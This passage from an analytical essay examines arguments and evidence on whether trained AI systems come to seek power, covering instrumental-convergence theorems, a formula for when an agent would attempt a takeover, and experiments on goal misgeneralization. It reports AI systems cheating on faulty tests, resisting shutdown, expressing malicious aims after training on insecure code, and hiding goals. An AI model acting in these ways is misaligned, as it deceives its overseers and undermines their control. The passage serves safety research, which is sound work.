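The usual informal defence is that people will soon deploy misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that the two premises require different kinds of misalignment. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The second premise holds only for systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that value some other goal so much that achieving it would outweigh the harm.

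Examples of misalignment in the literature are much milder. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it should have used them to open chests. Thorstad points out that such systems are very simple, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

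This answers the worry that a powerful system would take an instruction too literally. It is weaker evidence about the system's goals, because a system hiding its goals would give the same answer. A system can also understand an instruction and still face a grader that rewards something else. The coding agent that writes in a wrong answer to pass a faulty test may understand that its user wanted a correct program. But cheating on a test is very different from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that nobody has shown how one would lead to the other.

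### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad makes three objections to Turner's theorem. One is that the theorem concerns the wrong claim. A proof that agents avoid shutdown would help explain why people could not stop a system that was already trying to take over, but it does not show that systems would try to take over. Power in Turner's sense is also compatible with benevolence, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek a better position from which to do so.

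This objection matters less for the drift claim than for Carlsmith's argument. The drift claim's third step is that systems with strong goals try to avoid shutdown and gain resources, which is closer to goal pursuit than to catastrophic goal pursuit. An agent that resisted shutdown for the sake of the whales would still fit this step, whatever happened to humanity afterwards.

A second objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. The agent can do things like count sheep there, but it can never leave. If Dreamland has 12 rooms and staying in the real world offers three outcomes, a random ranking of these 15 options has a 12 in 15 chance of putting a room first. By Turner's reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland, and developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

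One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the rooms as much the same. They would then count as a single outcome, and the agent would again stay in the real world three times in four. But it might also regard the three real-world outcomes as much the same, which would reduce the chance of staying to one in two. We therefore can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states in a model unless we know which differences between them it cares about.

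The remaining objection is to the relabelling, because an agent acts on the values it has rather than on a shuffled version of them. Thorstad prefers helping an old lady across the road to robbing her. Swapping the two values on paper does not show that he could easily have turned out to be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would increase the number of criminal rankings without making him any more likely to have one. The same could be true of an AI system that learned its values from reasonably well-chosen training.

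This is a good objection to reading the theorem as a forecast. It does not establish the opposite forecast, because it assumes that training an AI system is enough like raising a child to rule out most of the alternatives. When several motives lead to the same score, as with the reward-seeker and the schemer, a slightly different training run could have produced a different motive.

### Tarsney's qualified defence

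Turner's theorem also assumes that an agent adds up rewards over time, but many goals don't work that way. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looked for a more general result. In his model, agents move through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that lead to final outcomes. An agent has more power at a position in the tree where it can bring about a wider range of "lotteries", or probability distributions over outcomes.

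Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its utilities come from a distribution that meets three conditions: swapping outcomes does not change the probabilities, every pattern of utilities is possible, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. He asked whether such an agent would choose the more powerful of two positions, and the answer depends on what "more powerful" means.

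| How the stronger position compares with the weaker one | What a random agent does |
| --- | --- |
| It offers every lottery the weaker one does, and others | More likely to choose it |
| It also extends the range in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| It offers a wider range, but only after someone swaps the outcomes' labels | At least as likely to choose it |
| It extends the range in every direction after such a swap | More likely to choose it |

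Suppose one position lets an agent choose between outcomes A and B, and another leads only to A. Half of all random agents prefer B, so they choose the first position. The rest prefer A, which they can get from either position, so they pick one at random. On average, three quarters of agents therefore choose the first position. By contrast, a resource that helped with every possible goal would let an agent get more of whatever it wanted, so any agent with preferences would want it.

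Survival fits this analysis fairly well. A destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, so only one lottery remains. If the agent could usually get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival keeps that option and adds others. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Both examples are somewhat idealised, and real choices seldom add options without closing off others.

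Gallow had complained that some definitions make power trivially useful, such as defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. Tarsney accepts that his results are elementary, but points out that they have a less trivial consequence. An agent that values a stronger position may give something up or take a risk to get it, and where the range grows in every direction, it will take any sufficiently small risk.

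### When power cannot be compared

Tarsney then proved that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth.

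An agent that is easy to please likes three of the outcomes and dislikes one. If each good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the first position lets this agent rule out the bad outcome, for an expected utility of 1, while the second gives it five sixths. An agent that is hard to please likes only one outcome, and gets a third from the first position and a half from the second. Which position looks more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goals, and nobody can predict which one it will choose without knowing something about them. Instrumental convergence was supposed to make such predictions possible without that knowledge.

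The prediction is much better when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No ordinary position could then offer much that it lacked. The agent would still have to weigh this against the risk of failing. Give absolute power a utility of 1, failure a utility of f and ordinary life a utility of u. The agent seeks power if its chance of success is greater than

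(u − f) ÷ (1 − f)

Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. To justify an attempt, it needs a chance of success above 30 percent if it values ordinary life at 0.3, and above 95 percent if it values ordinary life at 0.95. A contented agent might therefore leave people in charge even when it could probably defeat them, whereas one that got little from its present position would accept a much lower chance of success.

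Tarsney expects his results to be less informative about a world with many powerful actors, where no system can hope for complete control and pursuing power has serious drawbacks. He also notes that one agent can gain power without another losing it. If everyone sharing a pizza will accept anyone's choice of toppings, each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

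An agent might also dislike seeking power, regardless of what the power would help it achieve. Tarsney suggests that, if nobody knows anything about the agent's goals, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so the general tendency to seek power could still hold. But developers are not in this position, because they can try to train the aversion into a system. Whether they succeed depends on the training.

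### Gallow's narrower list

Gallow had also assumed that an agent's desires are random, but he examined the items on Bostrom's list one by one. He found that such agents, if rational, tend to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and choose options that give them more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other items, which include acquiring resources.

The bias against chance appears when an agent has at least three options. Suppose two options each lead to a guaranteed outcome, the third gives an even chance of two other outcomes, and the value of every outcome is random between 0 and 1. The gamble's value is the average of two outcomes' values, so it is rarely very high or very low. The gamble is the best option in about 29 percent of cases, and each guaranteed option is best in about 35 percent.

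An agent with these biases need not be hostile to people. Disempowering humanity could leave it with fewer options, for instance because it would have fewer agents to interact with. An agent might also prefer to have more choices later without wanting to maximise its chance of having them. Thorstad takes Gallow's work to show that predicting dangerous power-seeking requires more than minimal assumptions about what an agent wants.

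Even the claim that rational agents will try to preserve their goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality, which tells an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, does not require this. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it has not failed to serve any of its goals. This seems right about a goal that simply disappears. It is less convincing when an agent decides today whether to let someone change its goals tomorrow, because today it still has the old goal and can foresee that the change would make achieving it less likely. Omohundro's and Bostrom's warnings were mostly about decisions like this.

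### Is the concept incoherent?

Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further than Gallow or Thorstad, arguing that writers have used the term "instrumental convergence" so loosely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction, and that its definition is probably beyond repair. Arepo compares the thesis with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had any evidence, and notes that most of them failed. Even on the most charitable interpretation, Arepo argues, instrumental convergence is a poor model of how AI behaves, though many people who work on AI safety rely on it when they predict a takeover. Arepo warns that this reliance could do harm by supporting warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

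The charge of incoherence is too strong. Turner and Tarsney both give exact definitions and prove theorems from them, and one of Tarsney's theorems states where comparisons of power fail. Arepo's complaint about prediction is more convincing. The precise versions of the thesis concern random goals or idealised choices, but people apply the informal version to real systems. Proving the precise versions does little to justify confidence in the informal one.

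Defenders can fall back on a narrower argument that does not involve random goals. Companies want AI to complete long, difficult projects, and any system that does so has to secure the means. This is plausible, but it supports only a limited kind of power-seeking when a project has an end. A system asked to build one stadium needs land, money and permission only until the stadium is finished, while one asked to build as many as possible always has a use for more. How widely the argument applies therefore depends partly on which tasks people set and on whether the system treats them as finished.

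Systems might also seek power for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, suggests that a language model could acquire the tendency by adopting a power-hungry character or through reinforcement learning. Such a model might be excellent at hacking but bad at judging whether its plan could work, and it could carry out dangerous actions while attempting a takeover that had no chance of success. A system that sought power only as a means to its goals would have reason not to attempt this, so catching an AI system seeking power would not necessarily confirm Bostrom's thesis. Researchers would also need to check whether it stopped when power was no longer useful for its task.

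### A theorem about trained goals

Tarsney says he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones. To support the drift claim's third step, a theorem would have to use the goals that training actually produces instead of random goals. In the four-outcome example, Turner's theorem in effect weights all 24 rankings equally. Suppose instead that training has a 95 percent chance of producing a system that puts obeying a shutdown order first, and otherwise produces a random ranking. The probability that the system does best by staying on then falls from 75 percent to about 4 percent. But if the system puts obedience first only in situations like those in training, and half of the situations it meets after release are unlike them, the average probability rises to about 39 percent.

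So the theorem would need to describe how goals extend to new situations, though not to every possible one. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Even very strange preferences would do no harm if they were about situations the system will never encounter. The situations that matter most are those in which a system could gain a lot of power with a good chance of success, and these are also hard to reproduce in training.

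Researchers could support the drift claim by showing that, under the training methods companies use, gaining power in those situations would serve most of the likely goals, even after accounting for the drawbacks and the risk of failure. Evidence that ordinary training makes systems accept shutdown and limits on their resources, even in new situations, would count against the claim. Krakovna and Kramar's work would help with either task because it identifies the goals that remain possible after training, but nobody yet has a theory of how networks generalise that would give the probability of each goal.

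## The argument that design and data decide

Whether trained systems seek power depends largely on which goals training gives them, and many critics of the drift claim think developers decide those goals. The strongest version of their view is that optimisation does not by itself lead to any particular kind of system. It moves a system from its starting point towards whatever scores well, so the result depends on the training data, the grader and the job people build the system to do.

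The selection rule is compatible with this view. Suppose searchers have reached 97 percent of the population in the maze example, and the people running the mazes then start deducting points for computing time. If searchers now score 0.55 and left-turners still score 0.6, left-turners will be back in the majority after about 40 more rounds.

People who expect drift can accept this and reply that the graders companies use all reward results on long and varied tasks, which may push systems in the same direction however much the details differ. The disagreement is then about how much developers can still decide under that shared push.

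### Bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that researchers pictured advanced AI as a rational agent because they started from an idealised human decision-maker. He suggested looking instead at how people develop AI systems and what tasks those systems perform. Broad capability could then come from a growing collection of services, each with a bounded job. Some would be agents, but the reference entry *Comprehensive AI Services* describes agency in this model as an optional capability. In his *Book Review* of Drexler's work, Scott Alexander imagines a superintelligent Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and complicated puns better than any human translator, but is still only a translation app.

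Drexler has since described how such services could carry out large projects. Some models draft alternative plans, others analyse them, and people choose one or ask for revisions. Other models then carry out specific tasks with limited authority and money, while still others monitor the results. Large organisations already work roughly like this. The limits apply to what each system may do and spend, so each one can be as intelligent as its makers can make it.

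A collection of bounded services can still behave like an agent as a whole. If the people reviewing the plans approve every one without reading it, the planners, executors and monitors together will pursue the project's goal and work around obstacles. The competitive pressure to remove slow human reviewers applies here too. One critic of the services model pointed out that it suits firms with a product to make better than it suits someone who wants a system to earn money by any means, with little supervision. People would still want that kind of system even if bounded services were available.

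### What training selects for

In 2019 Drexler mainly argued that developers could do without autonomous agents. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, went further and argued that training doesn't produce a drive to survive by default. People expect one, he thinks, because every intelligence they have met came from biological evolution. An animal that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants, so survival and reproduction have shaped all of its abilities. Training adjusts a network's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and researchers choose architectures and data for the same reason. None of this rewards a particular system for continuing to exist. Copies of a deployed model can also pool what they learn, so the knowledge outlasts any individual copy.

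Drexler calls the result "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He notes that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all. Omohundro's chess robot, which resisted shutdown so that it could play more chess, would need a goal that training to win does not supply.

Drexler accepts that instrumental convergence follows if a system acts on final goals, and that systems can acquire such goals, perhaps from long interaction in reinforcement learning or by copying people who want to live and gain power. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on particular design choices, which developers can change. He compares AI development to animal breeding and worries more about systems that please people in ways that damage their judgement and independence.

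The contrast with evolution is a good reason not to expect a basic survival instinct. It is weaker evidence against the drift claim, which is that systems would seek survival as a means to other goals, even without an instinct. A risk can also depend on choices that nearly every developer makes. Drexler describes training as predicting text, answering questions and following instructions, but training a model like Beam uses more processor time on graded, multi-step tasks than on predicting text.

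In a revised version of the essay from January 2026, *The Resource Frame*, Drexler adds that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, while he needs only one way of building capable systems that stay bounded. One such design would refute the claim that drift is logically necessary. It would not refute a forecast that the systems companies build will drift, since companies might not use that design. Drexler's claim that survival drives do not emerge by default is also a forecast, and it needs the same kind of evidence as his opponents' forecast.

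### Imitation without goals

Rohin Shah, who argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, gave another example of capability without goals. He argued that a system that learns to do whatever some demonstrator would do can act in the world without being goal-directed.

One reader objected that imitating a planner may require planning. Suppose a program learns by copying the searcher in thousands of mazes. When a new wall goes up, the program can match the searcher only by finding the detour, and it is hard to see how it could reliably find one without searching. A program that doesn't search will get stuck, and so isn't much of an agent.

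Shah answered first that people are only partly goal-directed, so a system that imitates them need not be more goal-directed than they are. His second answer was that an assistant that adopts a person's goal behaves differently from an agent with its own goal. If Shah stops pursuing X and starts pursuing Y, and his assistant switches with him, then the assistant was never committed to X and had no reason to protect it. If the assistant came across a new kind of resource, it might wait to find out what Shah would do with it, whereas an agent with its own goal would take the resource.

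This second answer applies only while the assistant keeps learning from him. Shah agreed that a network whose training ended while the person it was imitating was pursuing X would probably go on pursuing X. Imitation also limits performance, because a more capable imitator only gets better at predicting the same person, whereas a person who became more capable would get better at achieving their own aims. Shah listed the wish to exceed human performance among the reasons people might build goal-directed systems, and developers now use reinforcement learning for that purpose.

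### Characters learned from text

Pre-training, which is imitation on a huge scale, comes first, and Carlsmith thinks this order matters. A language model has to learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" to predict their writing, so it already has these concepts when later training starts to shape its motives. By contrast, natural selection could not have made humans care about genetic fitness as such, because until recently no human had the concept. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand honesty without being honest, and claims only that learning human concepts early makes human-like motives more likely.

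*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) turned this idea into an account of how AI assistants work. To predict the text of a story or a forum argument, a model has to represent the people in it, including what they believe and want. Pre-training therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training picks out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. According to this account, when training rewards a response, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would give it.

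This explains why models that researchers trained to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so the training made a malicious character more probable. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user's prompt asked for insecure code, because writing it was then just following instructions. Researchers also found a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o, a pattern of activity that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters.

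The human text that models learn from also includes villains. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, find it extremely implausible that the company's training had rewarded an interest in paperclips. The interest probably came from stories about AI. In another experiment they describe, adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pre-training text improved the finished assistant's behaviour, while descriptions of badly behaved AI worsened it. If the account is right, a trained model might well seek power, but its training text would explain this better than any general tendency of optimisation.

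Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character accounts for. The network might resemble an operating system that runs the character and has no aims itself. Or it might have its own aims and hide them behind the character. Between these possibilities, it might contain a simple mechanism that chooses among characters. Training a model to keep users engaged, for example, could produce a mechanism that switches to whichever character each user finds most engaging, although no single character has the goal of keeping users engaged.

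They report one experiment in which the Assistant's preferences appeared outside its own part of a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin flip. The message offered the model a task it liked for heads and a harmful one for tails. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many variants of the test, the same model before its later training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

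Marks and his co-authors also accept that much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could create agency that doesn't belong to any persona. Networks that started from random numbers have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing a human game, so their agency cannot have come from a persona. Marks and his co-authors had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when companies greatly expanded this kind of training. The expansion has continued since, so this observation is weak evidence about newer models.

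### Goals written in plain language

Developers can also decide where a system keeps its goals. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in text files. In the simulated town of Smallville, for instance, each agent had a written backstory and a running record of its experiences, and the language model used both to write a plan for the agent's next day.

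The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that this design eases three problems:

- Rewards that miss the point: a program trained on a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished. The developer of a language agent can write down that the goal is to finish the race.
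- Goal misgeneralisation: a program that collected shields as protection from monsters kept collecting them after the monsters had gone. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents can reliably tell a means from an end.
- Opaque decisions: people can read the agent's goals and plans, whereas they cannot read a network's parameters.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Carlsmith's probability estimates for four steps towards catastrophe once AI reaches a general, roughly human level. Multiplying these gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10 percent. They suggest that language agents should reduce this by about a factor of ten. Kirk-Giannini later stressed, in reply to a critic, that the claim is about people losing control of AI, not misusing it.

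A reduction that large requires that the sentence in the file actually guides the agent. The language model receives that sentence as an instruction, but it may have acquired other motives in training. Companies now build many agents this way, but they also use reinforcement learning to make the underlying model better at agents' tasks. A model that had learned to circle the lagoon for points might keep doing so even if the file told it to finish the race. Readable files would still help, though less, by making such a conflict easier to notice.

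### OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment

The best experimental support for the view that design and data decide comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced 5 percent of the data in a reinforcement-learning run with invented but realistic conversations, and rewarded the model for showing good character in them. The conversations covered fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains. In one conversation, a user wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for an important visitor. A good answer avoids risking the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain. The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, on only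 the usual data.

The model with the trait data did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The gains included less deception, less flattery of users, less cheating on programming tests and better medical answers. Scores on tests of science, mathematics and programming did not fall.

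A second model was trained with trait data about health only. It did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, including some unrelated to health. On programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, compared with 0.136 for ordinary training. It also did better on a separate test of general misalignment, but that improvement could easily have been chance.

The researchers then repeated the main experiment with the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked, whereas rewarding the traits had significantly improved seven. Training on conversations about difficult situations was therefore not enough without a grader that rewarded the traits.

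The selection rule suggests how 5 percent of the data could have such a large effect. Suppose that in the other 95 percent, a cheating motive scores 0.02 more than an honest one because a few tests contain errors. In the trait conversations, the honest motive scores 0.5 more. Cheating gains 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 on average and loses 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so training favours honesty overall. But a model that learned to be honest in conversations and to cheat on tests would score higher than one that was always honest. The trait conversations therefore work only if one motive governs both kinds of behaviour, or if training never produces such a model. The health-only result is evidence that behaviour in different domains is linked in this way, as the persona account predicts.

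Jagadeesh and colleagues also put the models under pressure by adding instructions to play a harmful or a helpful character. The average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations were:

| Added instruction | Ordinary training | With trait data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give forbidden mental-health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 |
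| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The trait data made the model harder to push towards harm but about as easy to push towards careful answers. The researchers next trained models to give bad medical advice. On the general misalignment test, the score of a model that had been through the trait training fell by 0.08, against 0.36 for a comparison model. This result is harder to interpret because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and any large amount of reinforcement learning might have made the behaviour harder to change.

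Some of the improvement came from caution. The model with the trait data refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the other model, and 2.7 percent of everyday requests, compared with 1.5 percent. But when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. Some of the improvement might also have come from a better ability to detect tests. On 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations, which are probably harder to detect as tests, the model did better on 14, but by only 3.6 points on average.

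The experiment was also a targeted effort, so it does not show what happens by default. The model with ordinary training is closer to the default, and its score of 0.136 for not cheating is poor. The results show that developers can offset part of any push from ordinary training with little downside, but not whether the traits would last through much longer training in which honesty lowered the score.

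### Why believers in drift are not persuaded

In reply to Grace's list of counterarguments, Nate Soares of MIRI, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said that narrow non-optimisers can exist but won't matter. On this view, Drexler is right about translation apps, but such systems will not cure cancer or design a new industry. Like Barnett and Gillen, Soares thinks the ability to complete long and difficult tasks goes together with wanting things, in the sense of steering back towards an outcome whenever something gets in the way.

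Paul Christiano questioned the connection. A system could be very good at answering "Which action would do most to achieve X?" without wanting X, and people could ask it again whenever circumstances changed. Together, the system and its users would pursue X persistently, but the users could stop asking. This is a real difference in design, but it lasts only while people remain involved and have some judgement to contribute.

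Soares also criticised Grace's argument that AI might learn human values about as well as image generators learn human faces, which hardly ever come out without a nose. He answered that the image a face-recognition system rates as most face-like does not look human. Other researchers objected that generators don't work by searching for such an image, and that their most typical output is an ordinary face. Both points are correct, but they apply to different systems. A model that produces typical human behaviour stays close to its data, while one that searches for the highest-scoring action can end up far from anything in the data, where its picture of what people value may be wrong. Starting from human data is therefore less reassuring the more a system's training and use depend on finding the highest score.

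*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* raises a similar worry about the persona account. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, so it strengthens reasoning that achieves them, and it may pull a model away from the character it had before.

According to the essay, when several motives earn the same score, developers can also favour a good one without making the model give up any reward. They could discard attempts whose reasoning treats a faulty test as something to exploit, or give the model a way to report the fault. Companies have less reason to work on this than on improving performance, because a model's motives have little effect on its score.

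Carlsmith replies to the pessimists that AI can be safe without having exactly the right long-term goals. It needs to reject particular actions, such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown, and that leaves more room for error. He also objects that pessimists count each case of bad behaviour in a new situation as evidence but ignore the many cases of good behaviour. He concedes that a system with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of AI that is smarter than people and has strange motives.

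### What each side must show

If optimisation tends to push systems toward the same motives, systems that start out different should become more alike as training continues. Researchers could test this by preparing several models with different pre-training texts and different trait training, then giving them all the same long course of reinforcement learning, scored only on results. To support the case for drift, the models would have to converge on similar motives, such as reward-seeking, with trait training only delaying this. *Physics of RL* predicts such a delay when a bad motive starts out rare. The experiment would also have to vary the graders, because convergence under a single faulty grader would show only that models learn what that grader rewards.

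Those who think design and data decide need to show that the models stay different, even after training on the trait data stops and on tasks where good character lowers the score. They also need evidence that bounded systems can compete. A fair comparison would give the same months-long project to an autonomous agent and to a set of limited services, with people choosing between plans, and measure cost and quality. If the services cost 5 percent more, law or custom could probably keep them in use. If they cost ten times as much, Soares would be largely right that they won't matter, even if they all worked exactly as Drexler describes.

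## Evidence on whether training creates unintended goals

Experiments with small game-playing networks have shown that a system can learn a different goal from the one its reward describes, even when the reward is specified correctly. It is harder to test whether large language models acquire goals that nobody chose, and the best evidence dates from 2026.

### The coin experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right and going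 for the coin had earned the same reward during training, so the reward could not reinforce one more than the other.

When the researchers moved the coin to a random place in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents missed it far less often. An agent that always missed the displaced coins would score 0.98, while one that went for the coin would score 1. This small advantage favours the intended goal, whereas the faulty test cases gave cheating an equally small advantage over honest programming. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, describes an agent that came to pursue the coin just by continuing to learn in the altered levels, where it received no reward.

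It is less clear what the original agents had learned to pursue. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the wall at the end of the level. Agents reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, which suggests that they were moving right rather than heading for the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Two parts of the same network had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is misleading to describe the system as having a single goal.

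The same paper proposes a test of whether a mistaken agent is goal-directed. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were heading for a particular place with how probable it would be if the agent were following fixed responses. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9 percent that an agent was goal-directed when it went to where its target used to be, and 7 percent for an agent that got stuck when it started from a new square. The test uses only the agent's behaviour, so a network could pass it without searching through plans, just as a program that follows the left wall can get out of many mazes. Langosco and his co-authors state that their work does not demonstrate a learned optimiser.

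*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also defines the failure by behaviour, without requiring a system to represent a goal internally or desire anything. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the penalties it was accumulating. In another, the researchers gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When given 6 + 2 to evaluate, it asked what 6 was.

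More varied training prevented some of these failures. The program that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone had trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. Programs trained on 100-step episodes, which also included situations without monsters, did not make this mistake.

Even when the rewards are correct, training can leave a system's goal undetermined. The experiments are more limited as evidence that systems drift toward pursuing goals, because the researchers gave every system a goal and, in most cases, also arranged the coincidence that misled it.

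### Predicting which goal an agent learns

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how well an agent's training history predicts its goals. If unintended goals were unpredictable, developers could do little about them in advance. Brown and Young trained networks to move through small mazes to an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage, usually with a different target. This produced 108 agents, or 298 including those trained with a distracting object present. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that no agent had been rewarded for reaching.

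Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between, for example, a blue cross and a red ring, but each agent's choices mostly fit a ranking of the objects. The researchers scored each object for each agent based on the agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs. For about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often.

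Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. The agents kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still went for blue objects and for diamonds. When the two targets shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the new feature in the second target gained less than it would have if the targets had shared no feature.

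Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model, in which an object's value to an agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Each stage of training raises the values of the target's features until the target is worth a fixed amount, and the more noticeable feature gets the larger share of the increase. Suppose the fixed amount is 12, red and diamond are equally noticeable, and cross gets twice as large a share as red. Starting from zero, the values after training are:

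| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 8 | 8 | 4 |

In the second row, the first stage has already made red worth 6. A red cross therefore needs only 6 more to reach 12, so the cross shape ends up worth half what it would have been worth without the earlier training. The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of others.

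The model uses the same 57 parameters for all 298 agents. Among pairs where an agent had a clear preference, it identified the preferred object 87.7 percent of the time. This figure comes from the data that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but the model's error was almost as low on agents they had left out. Accuracy fell to 79 percent when they excluded attempts in which an agent reached neither object. A version of the model that used only the last stage of training was right 77.3 percent of the time, so the earlier stage clearly mattered. A version that ignored the order of the stages was right 87.1 percent of the time, which suggests that order usually matters less than it does in the table.

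These results support the view that design and data determine what a system becomes, since the goals followed regularly from the training history. They also suggest that later training may not erase an earlier goal, which matters for language models because they are trained in several stages. But Brown and Young used one type of network in toy mazes and trained each agent only once, and a language model's possible goals do not divide as neatly as colours and shapes.

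### Planning in networks not built to plan

According to the argument about learned optimisers, training on results can produce an internal search procedure. The clearest support comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays the game well although its designers gave it no explicit model of the game to plan with.

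The researchers searched the network for concepts that would be useful for planning, such as the direction in which the agent will push a box. They found such concepts and observed the network using them to build plans step by step. When they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed to match. This is the most important result, because altering a pattern that merely accompanied good play would not have steered the agent.

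Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, report similar behaviour in a more complex setting, where agents had to explore, remember patches of food and survive. The agents developed structured exploration and implicit planning, which the researchers could detect only with methods borrowed from neuroscience, not from rewards alone.

Reinforcement learning can also give language models procedures they barely had before. *Select and Improve* emphasised the choice among strategies already present in the pre-training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied a small model whose pre-training data they knew completely. It had learned single steps for rewriting strings of symbols. When they rewarded only correct final answers, the model first improved at the single steps, then combined them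 into valid shortcuts and reused those. They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on problems about simplifying logical circuits. After training, it needed only 16 attempts to reach compressed solutions that the original model rarely produced in 1,024. Checking a model before reinforcement learning therefore cannot reveal everything it might learn later, though what it learned here still depended on how pre-training had organised the single steps.

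None of these findings shows that a system has goals of its own. The Sokoban agent planned how to get boxes onto targets, which is what its designers rewarded. The language models found better ways to solve problems someone else had set. Planning helps a system pursue whatever goal it has, including an unintended one, but it does not show where the goal came from.

### The world-model theorem

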